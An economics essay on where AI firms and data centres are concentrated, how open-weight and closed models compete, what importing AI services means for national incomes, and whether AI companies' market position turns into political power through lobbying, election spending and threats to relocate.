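*The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), identified 1,246 companies that produce AI, including chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers. Nearly 700 are in the United States, about 250 are in China, and about 300 are spread across 30 other economies.

| Economy | AI firms worth over $500 million | Where most of their value lies |
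|---|---|---|
| United States | nearly 700 | Spread across all layers |
| China | about 250 | Applications |
| Euro area | 59 | Applications |
| Israel | 42 | Applications |
| Japan | 26 | Hardware |
| India | 22 | Cloud and related services |
| Canada | 22 | Applications |
| Taiwan | 20 | Hardware |
| South Korea | 15 | Hardware |

The number of AI firms in a country can be a poor guide to their weight in its economy. Taiwan's 20 AI firms were worth more than twice the country's GDP in 2025, and Korea's 15 made up 39 percent of its stock market. AI firms accounted for 40 percent of the stock market in the United States and less than 15 percent in every other economy for which Rishabh and Shreeti had figures.

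That 40 percent is easy to misread because it counts each company's whole value, including unrelated businesses such as a cloud company's grocery shops. The same firms had only about 13 percent of the revenue of American listed companies in 2024, but 23 percent of the investment in buildings and equipment. Investors expect a lot of growth from AI firms, and if they lower their expectations, the firms' share of the stock market will fall even if AI production stays the same.

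Rishabh and Shreeti began their list of firms with PitchBook, a commercial database, and included only firms worth more than $500 million because data on smaller ones are poor. This cutoff favours countries where investors pay high prices. The same start-up might be worth $600 million in San Francisco and $400 million in Lyon, and would make the list only in San Francisco.

GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, was then used to separate AI producers from companies that only use AI, based on PitchBook's short description of each firm, and people checked the results over several rounds. The model was instructed to assign each firm to a layer of the supply chain even if its description never mentioned AI, so an ordinary chip-testing firm may appear beside a chatbot developer. The Indian outsourcing companies Wipro and HCL appear under cloud infrastructure because no other category fitted them better.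 These choices probably affect the hardware and cloud totals more than the ranking of countries, since no plausible correction would bring China's 250 firms close to the American figure.

Countries that attract more venture capital also have more AI firms, even after Rishabh and Shreeti allow for the size of the economy and its spending on research. A country that scores ten points higher on a 100-point index of venture capital tends to have about 20 percent more AI firms. Bank lending matters much less, probably because a young software company has little to offer a bank as security. But investors also go where promising firms already are, so we can't tell from these figures whether the capital or the firms came first.

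AI firms invest mostly close to home. American AI firms made 64 percent of their deals with companies in the United States, and Chinese firms made 74 percent of theirs in China. Firms from every economy except China also invested heavily in American companies, which gives the United States capital that could have built up suppliers elsewhere.

### Where the laboratories and data centres are

Anthropic and OpenAI have their head offices in San Francisco, and Google's is about 35 miles to the south. So by Menlo's figures, companies based in the San Francisco Bay Area receive 95 percent of what businesses spend on model APIs. Many of the venture capital firms that finance start-ups also have offices there. Some of the research happens elsewhere, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

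CNN's *AI is powering an economy in which many Americans are falling behind* (2026) describes "AI Alley", a part of San Francisco where several large AI companies have gathered. The high salaries they pay have pushed up rents and house prices. A couple of miles to the west, more than 200 people were waiting for a place at a food pantry. The companies stay despite the higher rents and prices, which suggests that being near one another is very valuable to them.

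Data centres are much more scattered than AI laboratories. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster, but some of the biggest new sites are far from any laboratory, such as the one xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, and the one OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Krugman (2026) points out in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that the same capital would employ far more people in a factory, an office building or even a distribution centre than in a data centre.

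New York, San Francisco and Seattle have led US metropolitan areas in GDP growth, but employment there has not kept pace, according to Oxford Economics' *AI is driving divergent growth trends across US metros*. The top six areas now produce over half of US technology services output. Smaller university cities such as Madison and Boulder are also doing well. Eckert and colleagues found a similar split between pay and jobs in skilled services before AI.

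### Is AI making the rich and the richest cities richer?

In August 2026, The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* reported mounting evidence that AI is helping the richest people and cities pull further ahead. The claim about cities fits Oxford Economics' output figures but fits its job figures less well. Oxford Economics thinks immigration and demographic change have affected local job markets more than AI so far. Seattle and San Francisco were also growing fast before 2023, so comparing cities can't show how much of their recent lead is due to AI.

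For individuals, the best evidence concerns share ownership. If AI companies make up 40 percent of the stock market and their shares rise 20 percent while the rest stay level, a household with $1 million in a broad share fund gains $80,000, one with $10,000 gains $800, and one without shares gains nothing. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the wealth created by the AI boom had gone mostly to high-income Americans. A crash could erase these gains.

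Evidence from profits and pay is harder to interpret. American companies' profit margins reached 15.2 percent of the value they added in the second quarter of 2026, close to the highest since the Second World War. A Morgan Stanley analysis covered in Fortune (2026) found that higher prices, rather than productivity gains from AI, explained the high margins. The same article reports that firms more exposed to AI hired fewer junior staff relative to mid-level staff.

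ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that AI could narrow the income gap. If it replaced half of all lawyers, consultants and psychiatrists, there would be fewer high earners, and everybody else would pay less for those professionals' services. But as with the Manila call centre, clients would save money only if AI suppliers competed hard on price. So far, beginners seem to have lost more in hiring than senior professionals, which is not the change ITIF describes.

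The Washington Post's claim holds up fairly well for wealth and for the output of leading cities, but the supporting studies describe what happened during the AI boom and can't separate AI's effects from those of other changes at the time.

### How open-weight models compete

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that a few developers will continue to dominate the market. The best of them, mostly Chinese, trail the best closed models by only months. In the year to September 2026, open-weight models' share of the tokens used by American businesses rose from 11 to 19 percent, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent.

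Price explains the difference. An open-weight model cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, according to 岳, and a closed one about $0.70. If businesses use 19 million tokens from open models and 81 million from closed ones, they pay $2.47 for the open tokens and $56.70 for the closed, so open models get 4 percent of the money. Buyers still pay more than five times as much for most of their tokens, which suggests they think the extra months of progress, or the support that comes with a closed model, are worth the higher price. In Ramp's data, the leading closed models' share of spending rose slightly in October, from 67.7 to 69.5 percent.

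The market for open-weight models is also concentrated. Chinese developers receive 89 percent of what American businesses spend on these models. Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 61 percent, DeepSeek has 15 percent, and Meta's Llama has 7 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 0.41, the same as for model APIs as a whole. But Moonshot has much less control over prices than Anthropic, because other companies can run a published Kimi model on their own servers and charge less for it.

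Running a large model on your own chips is expensive. A model with one trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, would need a terabyte of memory, which is ten chips with 100 gigabytes each. At $30,000 a chip, that comes to $300,000 before paying for servers, electricity and engineers. A hospital that uses 10 million tokens a day could instead pay a hosting company $1.30 a day at the average open-model price. Buying the chips makes sense only for organisations that use enormous amounts of AI or can't let their data leave the building.

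Most users of open-weight models will therefore depend on a host, and five American companies own most of the chips that hosts need. Open weights considerably reduce the power of model developers but hardly affect that of cloud companies.

### Customers with two suppliers

Many businesses already buy from more than one developer. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI from some supplier, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, about half of those that bought any AI. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) describes firms moving between models as performance, prices and rules about data change.

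The average price per token that Kharazian tracks fell 21 percent in a month, and a third serious competitor may push it lower. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose from 4.1 percent in September to 6.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects the company to make the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic a three-way race.

Market shares can shift quickly without the market becoming less concentrated. Google lost more than half of its share of API spending in a year, and nearly all of the lost share went to the two companies ahead of it. Customers may also find it harder to leave once they have built agents around one supplier's tools. In VentureBeat's survey, 69 percent of the companies that had OpenAI's agent platform made it their main one, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's. A business that uses two models for chat but runs its accounts on one supplier's agents has less freedom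 to switch than you would expect from its number of contracts.

### Supply and use on the map

OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, about one in eight worldwide. Yet only 32 of the 76 larger economies that Rishabh and Shreeti examined have an AI firm worth over $500 million. Most of the other 44 probably have many people who use AI every day, since a user needs only a phone and an internet connection.

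The most detailed comparison covers the European Union. Buarque, Casas and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, mapped AI across its regions, which are about the size of Tuscany or Brittany. Most of the more than 27,000 groups of related AI patents they counted came from a few regions in Germany, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and northern Italy. They also used surveys of workers, statistics on companies' adoption of AI, and estimates of how many jobs involve tasks that AI can do.

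Workers use AI in far more places than inventors patent it. Adoption by companies is distributed more like patents, with a few rich regions well ahead. Workers often start using a chatbot before their employer has a plan for it, whereas a company has to reorganise its work, train people and connect the software to its records. Richer regions scored higher on all six measures, so workers' use of AI is also uneven. The patents date from 1980 to 2019, before chatbots became popular, so the regions that were strong then may not be the ones that build AI products now.

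Spending on AI is much more concentrated than its use. The United States was by far the largest market for cloud services in late 2025, well ahead of the entire Asia-Pacific region, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Most of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, which tend to cluster in San Francisco and New York, so the laboratories probably have many of their best customers nearby.

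The median company in that top 1 percent spends $10,200 a month on AI for each employee. At that rate, a San Francisco start-up with 50 employees spends $510,000 a month, the same amount as 25,500 accountants in rural Portugal with $20 monthly subscriptions.

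## What happens to countries that buy AI services from abroad?

An accountant in Portugal who subscribes to ChatGPT is importing a service, and most countries import most of their AI. Imported AI changes a country's income in three ways. Companies and households pay less for work that AI can do, local firms that used to sell that work lose customers, and part of the money goes to the foreign owners of the models and chips.

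Suppose companies in one country pay local lawyers, translators and accountants $5 billion a year for work that a foreign AI service then takes over. The companies save $5 billion minus the AI bill. The professionals lose $5 billion minus whatever they earn in other work. National income therefore changes by what the professionals earn in other work minus the AI bill.

| Share of the lost income that the professionals earn back | AI bill of $0.5 billion | AI bill of $4 billion |
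|---|---|---|
| All | +$4.5 billion | +$1 billion |
| Half | +$2 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| None | −$0.5 billion | −$4 billion |

A country that buys AI services from abroad gains if its professionals earn back enough of the income they lose. They have to earn back more than a tenth if AI is cheap and more than four fifths if it is expensive. In countries that export professional services, such as India and the Philippines, the savings go to clients abroad.

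### From faster tasks to higher incomes

The most detailed estimate of these effects comes from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and Harvard. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimate how much AI will add over ten years to real income per person, meaning what people's incomes can buy. They start with the productivity of each sector in each country:

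productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks that AI can speed up × rise in the share of firms using AI

They use a gain of 30 percent per task, based on experiments with workers in jobs such as coding and customer service. AI can speed up about 48 percent of tasks in finance, by the narrower of their two measures. If the share of financial firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points, productivity in finance rises by 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.40, or about 5.8 percent.

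Adoption is the hardest part to forecast. Filippucci and colleagues count a firm as an adopter only if it uses AI intensively in its main business, as about 4 percent of firms did in the average OECD country in 2024. They assume that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then fast, as it did for computers and the internet. Countries that start later follow the same curve with a delay. In their fastest scenario, based on mobile phones, adoption rises from about 6 to 63 percent of firms in the United States and from about 1 to 29 percent in Chile. The gap grows from 5 to 34 percentage points, although it would close again later.

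They then put these productivity gains into a model of 76 countries and 45 sectors that buy from one another. Higher productivity lowers prices, buyers switch towards cheaper suppliers, and workers move between sectors until supply equals demand in every market. In the central scenario, AI raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country, which makes income about 1 to 10 percent higher after a decade. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top of this range, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom.

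Rich countries gain more from AI because they adopt it sooner and because finance, software and professional services make up more of their economies. Adoption matters more than the mix of industries. If every country adopted AI at the American rate, even those that gain least would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, instead of about 0.1.

The adoption figures are therefore crucial, and some are weak. Filippucci and colleagues had no comparable surveys for Latin America, so they estimated adoption there from internet use, skills, data centres and similar indicators. Their estimate for India using the same method was that only 0.04 percent of firms used AI intensively. Several surveys found much higher adoption in India than in the United States, so they also ran a version with 9.3 percent, more than 200 times as high. Another survey found adoption in Mexico,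 Colombia and Costa Rica closer to the US level than they had estimated, but it was conducted online and probably overrepresented firms that already used AI.

### Can a country live off other countries' gains?

Filippucci and colleagues also ran the model once for each country, assuming that it alone does not adopt AI. The median OECD country then gains only about 0.03 points a year, or 0.3 percent over the decade. It pays less for imports, but its exporters compete with foreign firms whose prices have fallen, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

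Countries lose the most competitiveness when they export the kind of work that AI speeds up. This loss subtracts about 0.2 points a year in Britain, which exports financial services, and Israel, which exports software, or roughly a quarter of what these countries gain in the central scenario. The loss is also large for Norway and Australia, because buyers of oil and minerals can easily switch suppliers.

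This result shows that countries need to use AI, not that they need to make it. The country in the test buys cheaper goods from foreign firms that use AI but doesn't use any itself. A Mexican bank that uses an American model counts as adopting AI, so the result isn't a warning against importing AI.

Trade may also speed up adoption if firms learn from their suppliers. A Mexican car maker that deals with an American logistics company might copy how it uses AI to manage stock. Filippucci and colleagues first assumed that AI use spreads through trade about as strongly as patented ideas do, and the extra gains were small. They then made the effect about six times stronger, which tripled Mexico's gain and raised those of Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica by 40 to 90 percent. Gains in several central and eastern European countries rose by 30 to 40 percent. But they chose the stronger effect to make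 adoption in Latin America rise as much as in the slowest EU countries, so the larger gains are a hypothetical result rather than a forecast.

### Payments to foreign owners

The estimates of 0.1 to 0.95 points come from a model with no AI suppliers, so they leave out what countries pay for AI, including both the cost of running it and the suppliers' profits. Filippucci and colleagues argue that this omission is reasonable as long as competition forces developers to pass most of the gains on to users through low prices. They also assume that AI doesn't change the share of people in work. These assumptions are close to the best case in the table of lawyers and accountants, in which everybody finds other work and the AI bill is almost nothing.

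Payments to foreign AI companies matter most for countries that gain little from AI. If AI raises a country's income by 3 percent over the decade and the country pays these companies 1 percent of its income, a third of the gain goes abroad. A country that gains only 1 percent and pays the same share is no better off. If competition between developers halves the price, the first country's net gain rises to 2.5 percent and the second's to 0.5 percent.

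The World Trade Organization modelled how AI would change incomes by 2040. In its slides, *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026), AI raises income from capital by 17 to 18 percent, the income of low-skilled workers by 6 to 7 percent, and that of medium- and high-skilled workers by about 3 percent. Countries whose people own little of that capital would miss much of the gain.

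### Will poorer countries catch up?

The table shows how much AI adds to GDP by 2040 in the simulations underlying the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*. The report compares what happens if poorer countries fall behind in digital infrastructure or catch up.

| Group of countries | No catch-up | Half the gap in digital infrastructure closes | Infrastructure improves and poorer countries also use AI more productively |
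|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 7.6% | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Middle-income | 10.6% | 12.4% | about 14% |
| High-income | 13.7% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| AI importers | 10.7% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| AI exporters | 13.8% | 13.0% | 13.6% |

In the WTO's scenarios, the high-income group gains nearly twice as much as the low-income group if poorer countries don't catch up. With both kinds of catch-up, low-income countries gain most. AI importers gain less than exporters in every scenario, but the difference shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.6. In a fourth scenario, where countries that are bad at producing AI services get better at it, hardly anyone gains anything extra. The WTO concludes that a country can benefit from AI without producing its own, because AI is easy to import and makes up only about 2 percent of world output in 2040.

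This conclusion depends on countries being able to keep buying AI at a reasonable price. The WTO's model treats AI as a service that firms pay for, but none of its scenarios varies suppliers' market power or cuts off supply. The GDP figures also include profits that go to foreign owners.

The forecast for trade is less certain than the one for GDP. The WTO expects AI to raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, with about half of the increase coming from lower trade costs. Some of the model's inputs, such as a 19.5 percent fall in logistics costs and a 25.5 percent fall in translation costs, come from a survey of businesses. A year earlier, with different assumptions, the WTO had forecast an increase of 14 percent.

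Other economists are less hopeful that poorer countries will catch up. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, found that AI would widen income gaps between countries, and that the gaps would probably persist even if poorer countries prepared better and had better access to data and technology. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021, cited in Filippucci and colleagues) pointed to the industrial revolution, when early adopters pulled away from everyone else. If AI spreads as slowly as steam power did, the first column of the WTO's table is the best guide.

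Many developing countries compete on cheap labour, and the WTO warns that AI could make low wages less of an advantage because it favours production that uses a lot of capital and data. These countries have some protection in the short run, because only about 5 percent of jobs in low-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 30 percent in high-income ones. But the exposed jobs include the office work that some developing countries export.

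The WTO also assumes that AI makes trade cheaper, but governments may make it more expensive. In *AI in a Fragmenting World* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026), Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues study what happens when the world economy splits into rival blocs. Trade barriers and limits on data, technology and investment slow the spread of AI. But countries that keep links with several blocs can pick up trade that the blocs no longer do directly with each other, and may end up better off than without the split. To benefit, they need low barriers to AI-related trade and some local ability to use AI, and the rival blocs have to tolerate their neutrality.

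### Leicht's permanent periphery

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht uses "periphery" for the 193 countries that have no frontier AI developer of their own. He argues that people in these countries face greater risks than American workers do, because Americans who lose their jobs to AI can vote for a government that taxes the AI companies and shares out the money, while people in the periphery can't.

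Leicht also expects access to the best models to become less equal. Developers and the American government have reason to restrict access because rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, criminals can misuse it, and computing power is scarce. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model to a small group of organisations, all in the United States. When Anthropic wanted to add more organisations, the American government intervened. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start.

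Leicht expects people in the periphery to keep getting richer in absolute terms, but much more slowly than people in the leading countries, until they can buy little with their exports and their governments have little influence. AI would also disrupt their economies, because foreign firms could use it to undercut local firms and criminals could use it for attacks.

Many governments want to respond by building their own AI and making people use it. Leicht thinks this would make things worse, especially for middle powers, meaning rich or fairly rich countries such as Germany and Japan that can't match American spending on AI. The OECD formula shows why. If banks adopt the best foreign model, their productivity rises by 5.8 percent, as in the earlier example. Suppose the law instead allows them to use only a domestic model, which raises productivity per task by 20 percent instead of 30, and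 fewer banks adopt AI as a result, so adoption rises by 20 points instead of 40. Their productivity then rises by only 1.9 percent.

The banks are now less efficient than their foreign rivals and ask for protection too. Their customers pay more for banking and fall behind in turn, so the government has to protect more and more of the economy. Leicht notes that South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. An ageing country that shuts itself off while AI speeds up growth elsewhere would find it harder each year to open up again.

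### Does the frontier matter that much?

Leicht's argument depends on the newest models keeping a large advantage over slightly older ones. That seems doubtful for most office work, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

A constant delay need not produce a growing gap, though Leicht worries that the effects of even a two-month delay could compound. If AI raises annual income growth by 0.95 percentage points, the income of a country that is always two months behind is always about 0.16 percent lower than it would be without the delay. If AI adds 5 points, the gap is about 0.8 percent. The gap keeps widening only if growth keeps accelerating or if early users win customers permanently.

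Leicht is more persuasive about contests, such as cyber-attack and financial trading, where a model only has to be better than the opponent's. A hospital may be in serious trouble if its attackers have a newer model, even if its own was the best in the world two months earlier. He also expects the followers to fall further behind, because training is getting more expensive and some Chinese developers seem to be giving up open releases. If they did, buyers outside the United States would lose their main alternative. But the Chinese developer Moonshot was still publishing its models in 2026.

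The premise that access could be restricted is stronger, because this has already happened. In June, after the Mythos release, the American government used export controls to cut off foreign access to another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. But developers also have a strong commercial reason to sell abroad, because they need many buyers to cover the cost of training. Interruptions and delays therefore seem more likely than a permanent ban, at least for friendly countries.

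### Domestic capacity as insurance

A country can prepare for interruptions to foreign AI services without training a frontier model. It needs chips within its borders, open-weight models and people who know how to run the models on those chips. The WTO's finding that producing AI adds little to GDP doesn't settle whether this preparation is worth paying for, because no country loses access to AI services in its scenarios.

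Suppose AI adds 3 percent to the income of a $2 trillion economy, or $60 billion a year, and there is a 5 percent chance each year of losing foreign AI for a year. The expected loss is $3 billion a year. A domestic system that could preserve 70 percent of the gain during a cutoff would be worth up to $2.1 billion a year as insurance. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year on Epoch AI's figures, which is far too expensive to leave idle until an emergency. But if local firms use it all the time and its services cost $1.5 billion a year more than foreign ones, the insurance costs only that extra $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2.1 billion it could be worth.

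The true value could be higher, because suddenly losing access to AI may cost more than AI had added. A company that has replaced its bookkeepers can't hire them back in a week. But the insurance covers a loss of models better than a loss of chips. Installed chips keep working during an embargo but become outdated within a few years.

A fallback can also save money when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a foreign service is worth $10 per task to a company, and a domestic service based on an open-weight model is worth $7 and costs $2. Using the domestic service would leave the company $5 better off, so it won't pay more than $5 for the foreign one. Without the domestic service, a foreign supplier with no other rivals could charge nearly $10. The weaker service therefore keeps money in the country even if most companies never use it. This only works if companies are free to buy the better service,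 and Leicht mainly objects to policies that take away that freedom.

Buying from several countries is a cheaper way to protect against being cut off. If American and Chinese suppliers each have a 5 percent chance of cutting a country off in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25 percent. The risks might not be independent in a crisis, since either government could demand that the country stop dealing with the other.

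Leicht proposes that other countries host American developers' data centres in return for guaranteed use of the best models. The developers need sites, electricity and local consent, which these countries can offer. He thinks the United States would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose the computing capacity. Countries that make something AI developers can't do without, such as the Netherlands with its chip-making machines or South Korea with its memory chips, can bargain without hosting data centres.

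A country that hosts a data centre in exchange for access to foreign AI will have bargaining power only while computing is scarce, and that power will weaken as the chips age. The country could protect itself by asking for the right to run open-weight models on part of the data centre if its access is ever suspended.

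## Does control of AI services become political power?

A company that dominates a market may be able to turn that position into political power by influencing the government or threatening to leave. Its owners could gain influence at the expense of voters. Its home government could also use it against people abroad. But data centres need land and electricity, so local voters have some power over AI companies. Researchers have good evidence for some of these routes and almost none for others.

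### Do firms lobby more after they merge?

In 1914 Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued that firms with market power would also seek political power. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tested this claim using data on American companies from 1999 to 2017.

In one model, competition reduces what firms gain from a favourable rule. Suppose two firms sell the same service, each unit costs $1 to make, and the price is $13 minus the number of units sold. Each firm makes four units and earns $16. A new rule that keeps out a foreign product then lets the firms charge $3 more for the same quantity, so each makes five units and earns $25. The rule is worth $9 to each firm and $18 to the two together. If the firms had merged, the same rule would have raised their profit from $36 to $56.25, a gain of $20.25. The merged firm would therefore pay $10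 to lobby for the rule, but neither firm would do so alone.

Cowgill and colleagues compared the combined lobbying budgets of merging firms before and after they merged. After an average merger, combined spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 percent. It rose more when the firms were large or in the same industry. Trade associations also lobbied more. Mergers led some firms to set up their first in-house lobbying team, and firms with such a team lobbied in 87 percent of later half-years.

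Firms did not lobby much more in the six months before a merger, so the rise in lobbying was probably not just an effort to get the merger approved. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and in some versions of the test the rise was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Cowgill and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that compared whole industries and found no strong link between market concentration and the concentration of lobbying. The merger study may be more reliable because it follows the same firms over time. But it shows only that merged firms spend more on lobbying, which may not get them the rules they want.

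### What AI companies spend in Washington

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier spending, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple its earlier spending, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Together they spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Spending by major AI companies jumped again in the third quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

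A company's lobbying spending does not closely follow its position in the AI market. Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, nearly twice as much as Anthropic, but Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend only a sixth as much on Google's model APIs as on Anthropic's. Meta, whose models have few paying business users, spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Older and larger companies have more business to protect in Washington, and much of it is unrelated to AI.

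OpenAI and Anthropic increased their lobbying without a merger. Their sales were growing, but so was the number of proposed rules about data centres and advanced models. The increase could be a response to those proposals as much as a result of market power.

The sums are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent more on computing and infrastructure in an average hour than it had spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Both companies could therefore spend far more on lobbying if they expected it to work.

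### Did AI money win elections?

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits on political money. Much of the industry's money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

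The money came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

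Their biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The RAISE Act will still take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

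In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most the industry spent on a candidate in a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

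Win rates are a poor measure of what political money achieves. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) examines Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake's candidates won 86 of the 93 races it spent in (92 percent). They won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported candidates who lost.

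Political spending can also influence lawmakers without winning elections. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide to avoid the subject of AI, and election results would not show this. White argues that much of these groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the losses have weakened it. Nobody has measured how many bills lawmakers dropped or softened for this reason.

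Ethan Zuckerman's essay *AI's railroad to corruption*, published in *Prospect* in 2026, compares AI with the railways of the Gilded Age, the decades of rapid growth and great fortunes after the American Civil War. Both industries needed enormous amounts of capital, had a few powerful owners and wanted favours from the government. In the Crédit Mobilier scandal, insiders at the Union Pacific railway sold members of Congress cheap shares in the company building its federally supported line.

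The comparison with railways works less well for the companies' power over customers and lawmakers. Many farmers had only one railway within reach, whereas a business can change AI suppliers within a month. The largest AI developers and their backers also fund opposing campaigns on regulation, so lawmakers hear from both sides.

The railway comparison fits the public reaction better. Farmers' anger at the railways helped bring about rate regulation. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), opposition to data centres helped shape several important races that year.

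### Can an AI company threaten to leave?

Companies can also influence governments by threatening to move. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI will make this easier, because companies will rely less on people who live in a particular place and more on AI agents that can run in any data centre. Countries and states would then compete for companies by offering lower taxes and looser rules.

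The essay's main example is Delaware, the legal home of many large companies. Tesla and SpaceX have moved theirs to Texas, and others are leaving for Nevada. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on companies that have their legal home there, so it has good reason to listen to them. But a company can change its legal home with a shareholder vote and some paperwork, which is much easier than moving its operations.

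A developer can move a model to another country in minutes, but it can run the model there only if it has spare chips, and in 2026 chips were scarce. A company also has the most bargaining power before it builds. Suppose a state offers to waive $100 million a year in taxes to attract a data centre. If the state breaks its promise after the company has spent billions on the site, the company will probably pay the tax, because it can take the chips away but not the buildings or the power lines. When the chips wear out, the company can threaten to put the next ones elsewhere, and the state has to bargain again.

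Leaving can also mean giving up customers. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant losing hundreds of millions of potential users in Europe to competitors that stayed. The claim that AI will give companies more power to relocate is still conjecture.

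### Could owners stop needing voters?

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Oxford economist Carvalho describes how AI that matches people at most mental work could damage democracy. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences.

Carvalho argues that competition between countries leads governments to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. In this account, the companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They can then punish a country by cutting off the AI its economy depends on, as if its whole workforce had gone on strike.

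The next step in the argument is that governments and the rich would no longer depend on ordinary people. They have always needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which let ordinary people demand schools, pensions and the vote. If AI and robots could do the work and the fighting, the rich would have less reason to pay for public education or to support an income for people who lose their jobs.

Control of AI services might become political power through taxes. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike quickly cuts off most of that revenue. If it instead gets 80% from a few AI companies, a strike costs it little, and a threat from those companies could be much more serious.

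| Step in the argument | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| A few companies supply most AI | Three developers receive nearly all business spending on model APIs, but customers switch and open-weight models are only months behind |
| Governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules | The US government loosened its export rules for AI in 2025, but New York passed the RAISE Act and Washington blocked two models in June 2026 |
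| AI companies take over other industries | Developers lead in coding tools, while older software companies keep most of the market in fields such as human resources |
| AI companies become partners of the security services | Anthropic has promised the government early access to its models, and staff and computing for testing |
| AI replaces so many workers that the rich no longer need them | Studies have found little job loss so far, except perhaps among young workers |
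| The rich withdraw support for schools and welfare | Conjecture |

Carvalho accepts that the first part of the argument depends on how easily rivals can catch up with the leading companies. The part about workers does not depend on this, because people could lose their bargaining power even if a hundred companies sold AI.

Carvalho also thinks that people competing with AI may stop learning difficult skills, which would make them easier to replace. Similarly, managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model may put in less effort once they no longer own their cafés. If people across the economy invest less in education, they may also take less part in politics, since educated people are more likely to vote and join organisations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave open whether AI will have this effect.

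Lobbying is one proposed direct link between economic and political power. A 2014 study by Gilens and Page found that American policy follows the preferences of rich people and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. The study showed a correlation, and it predates modern AI.

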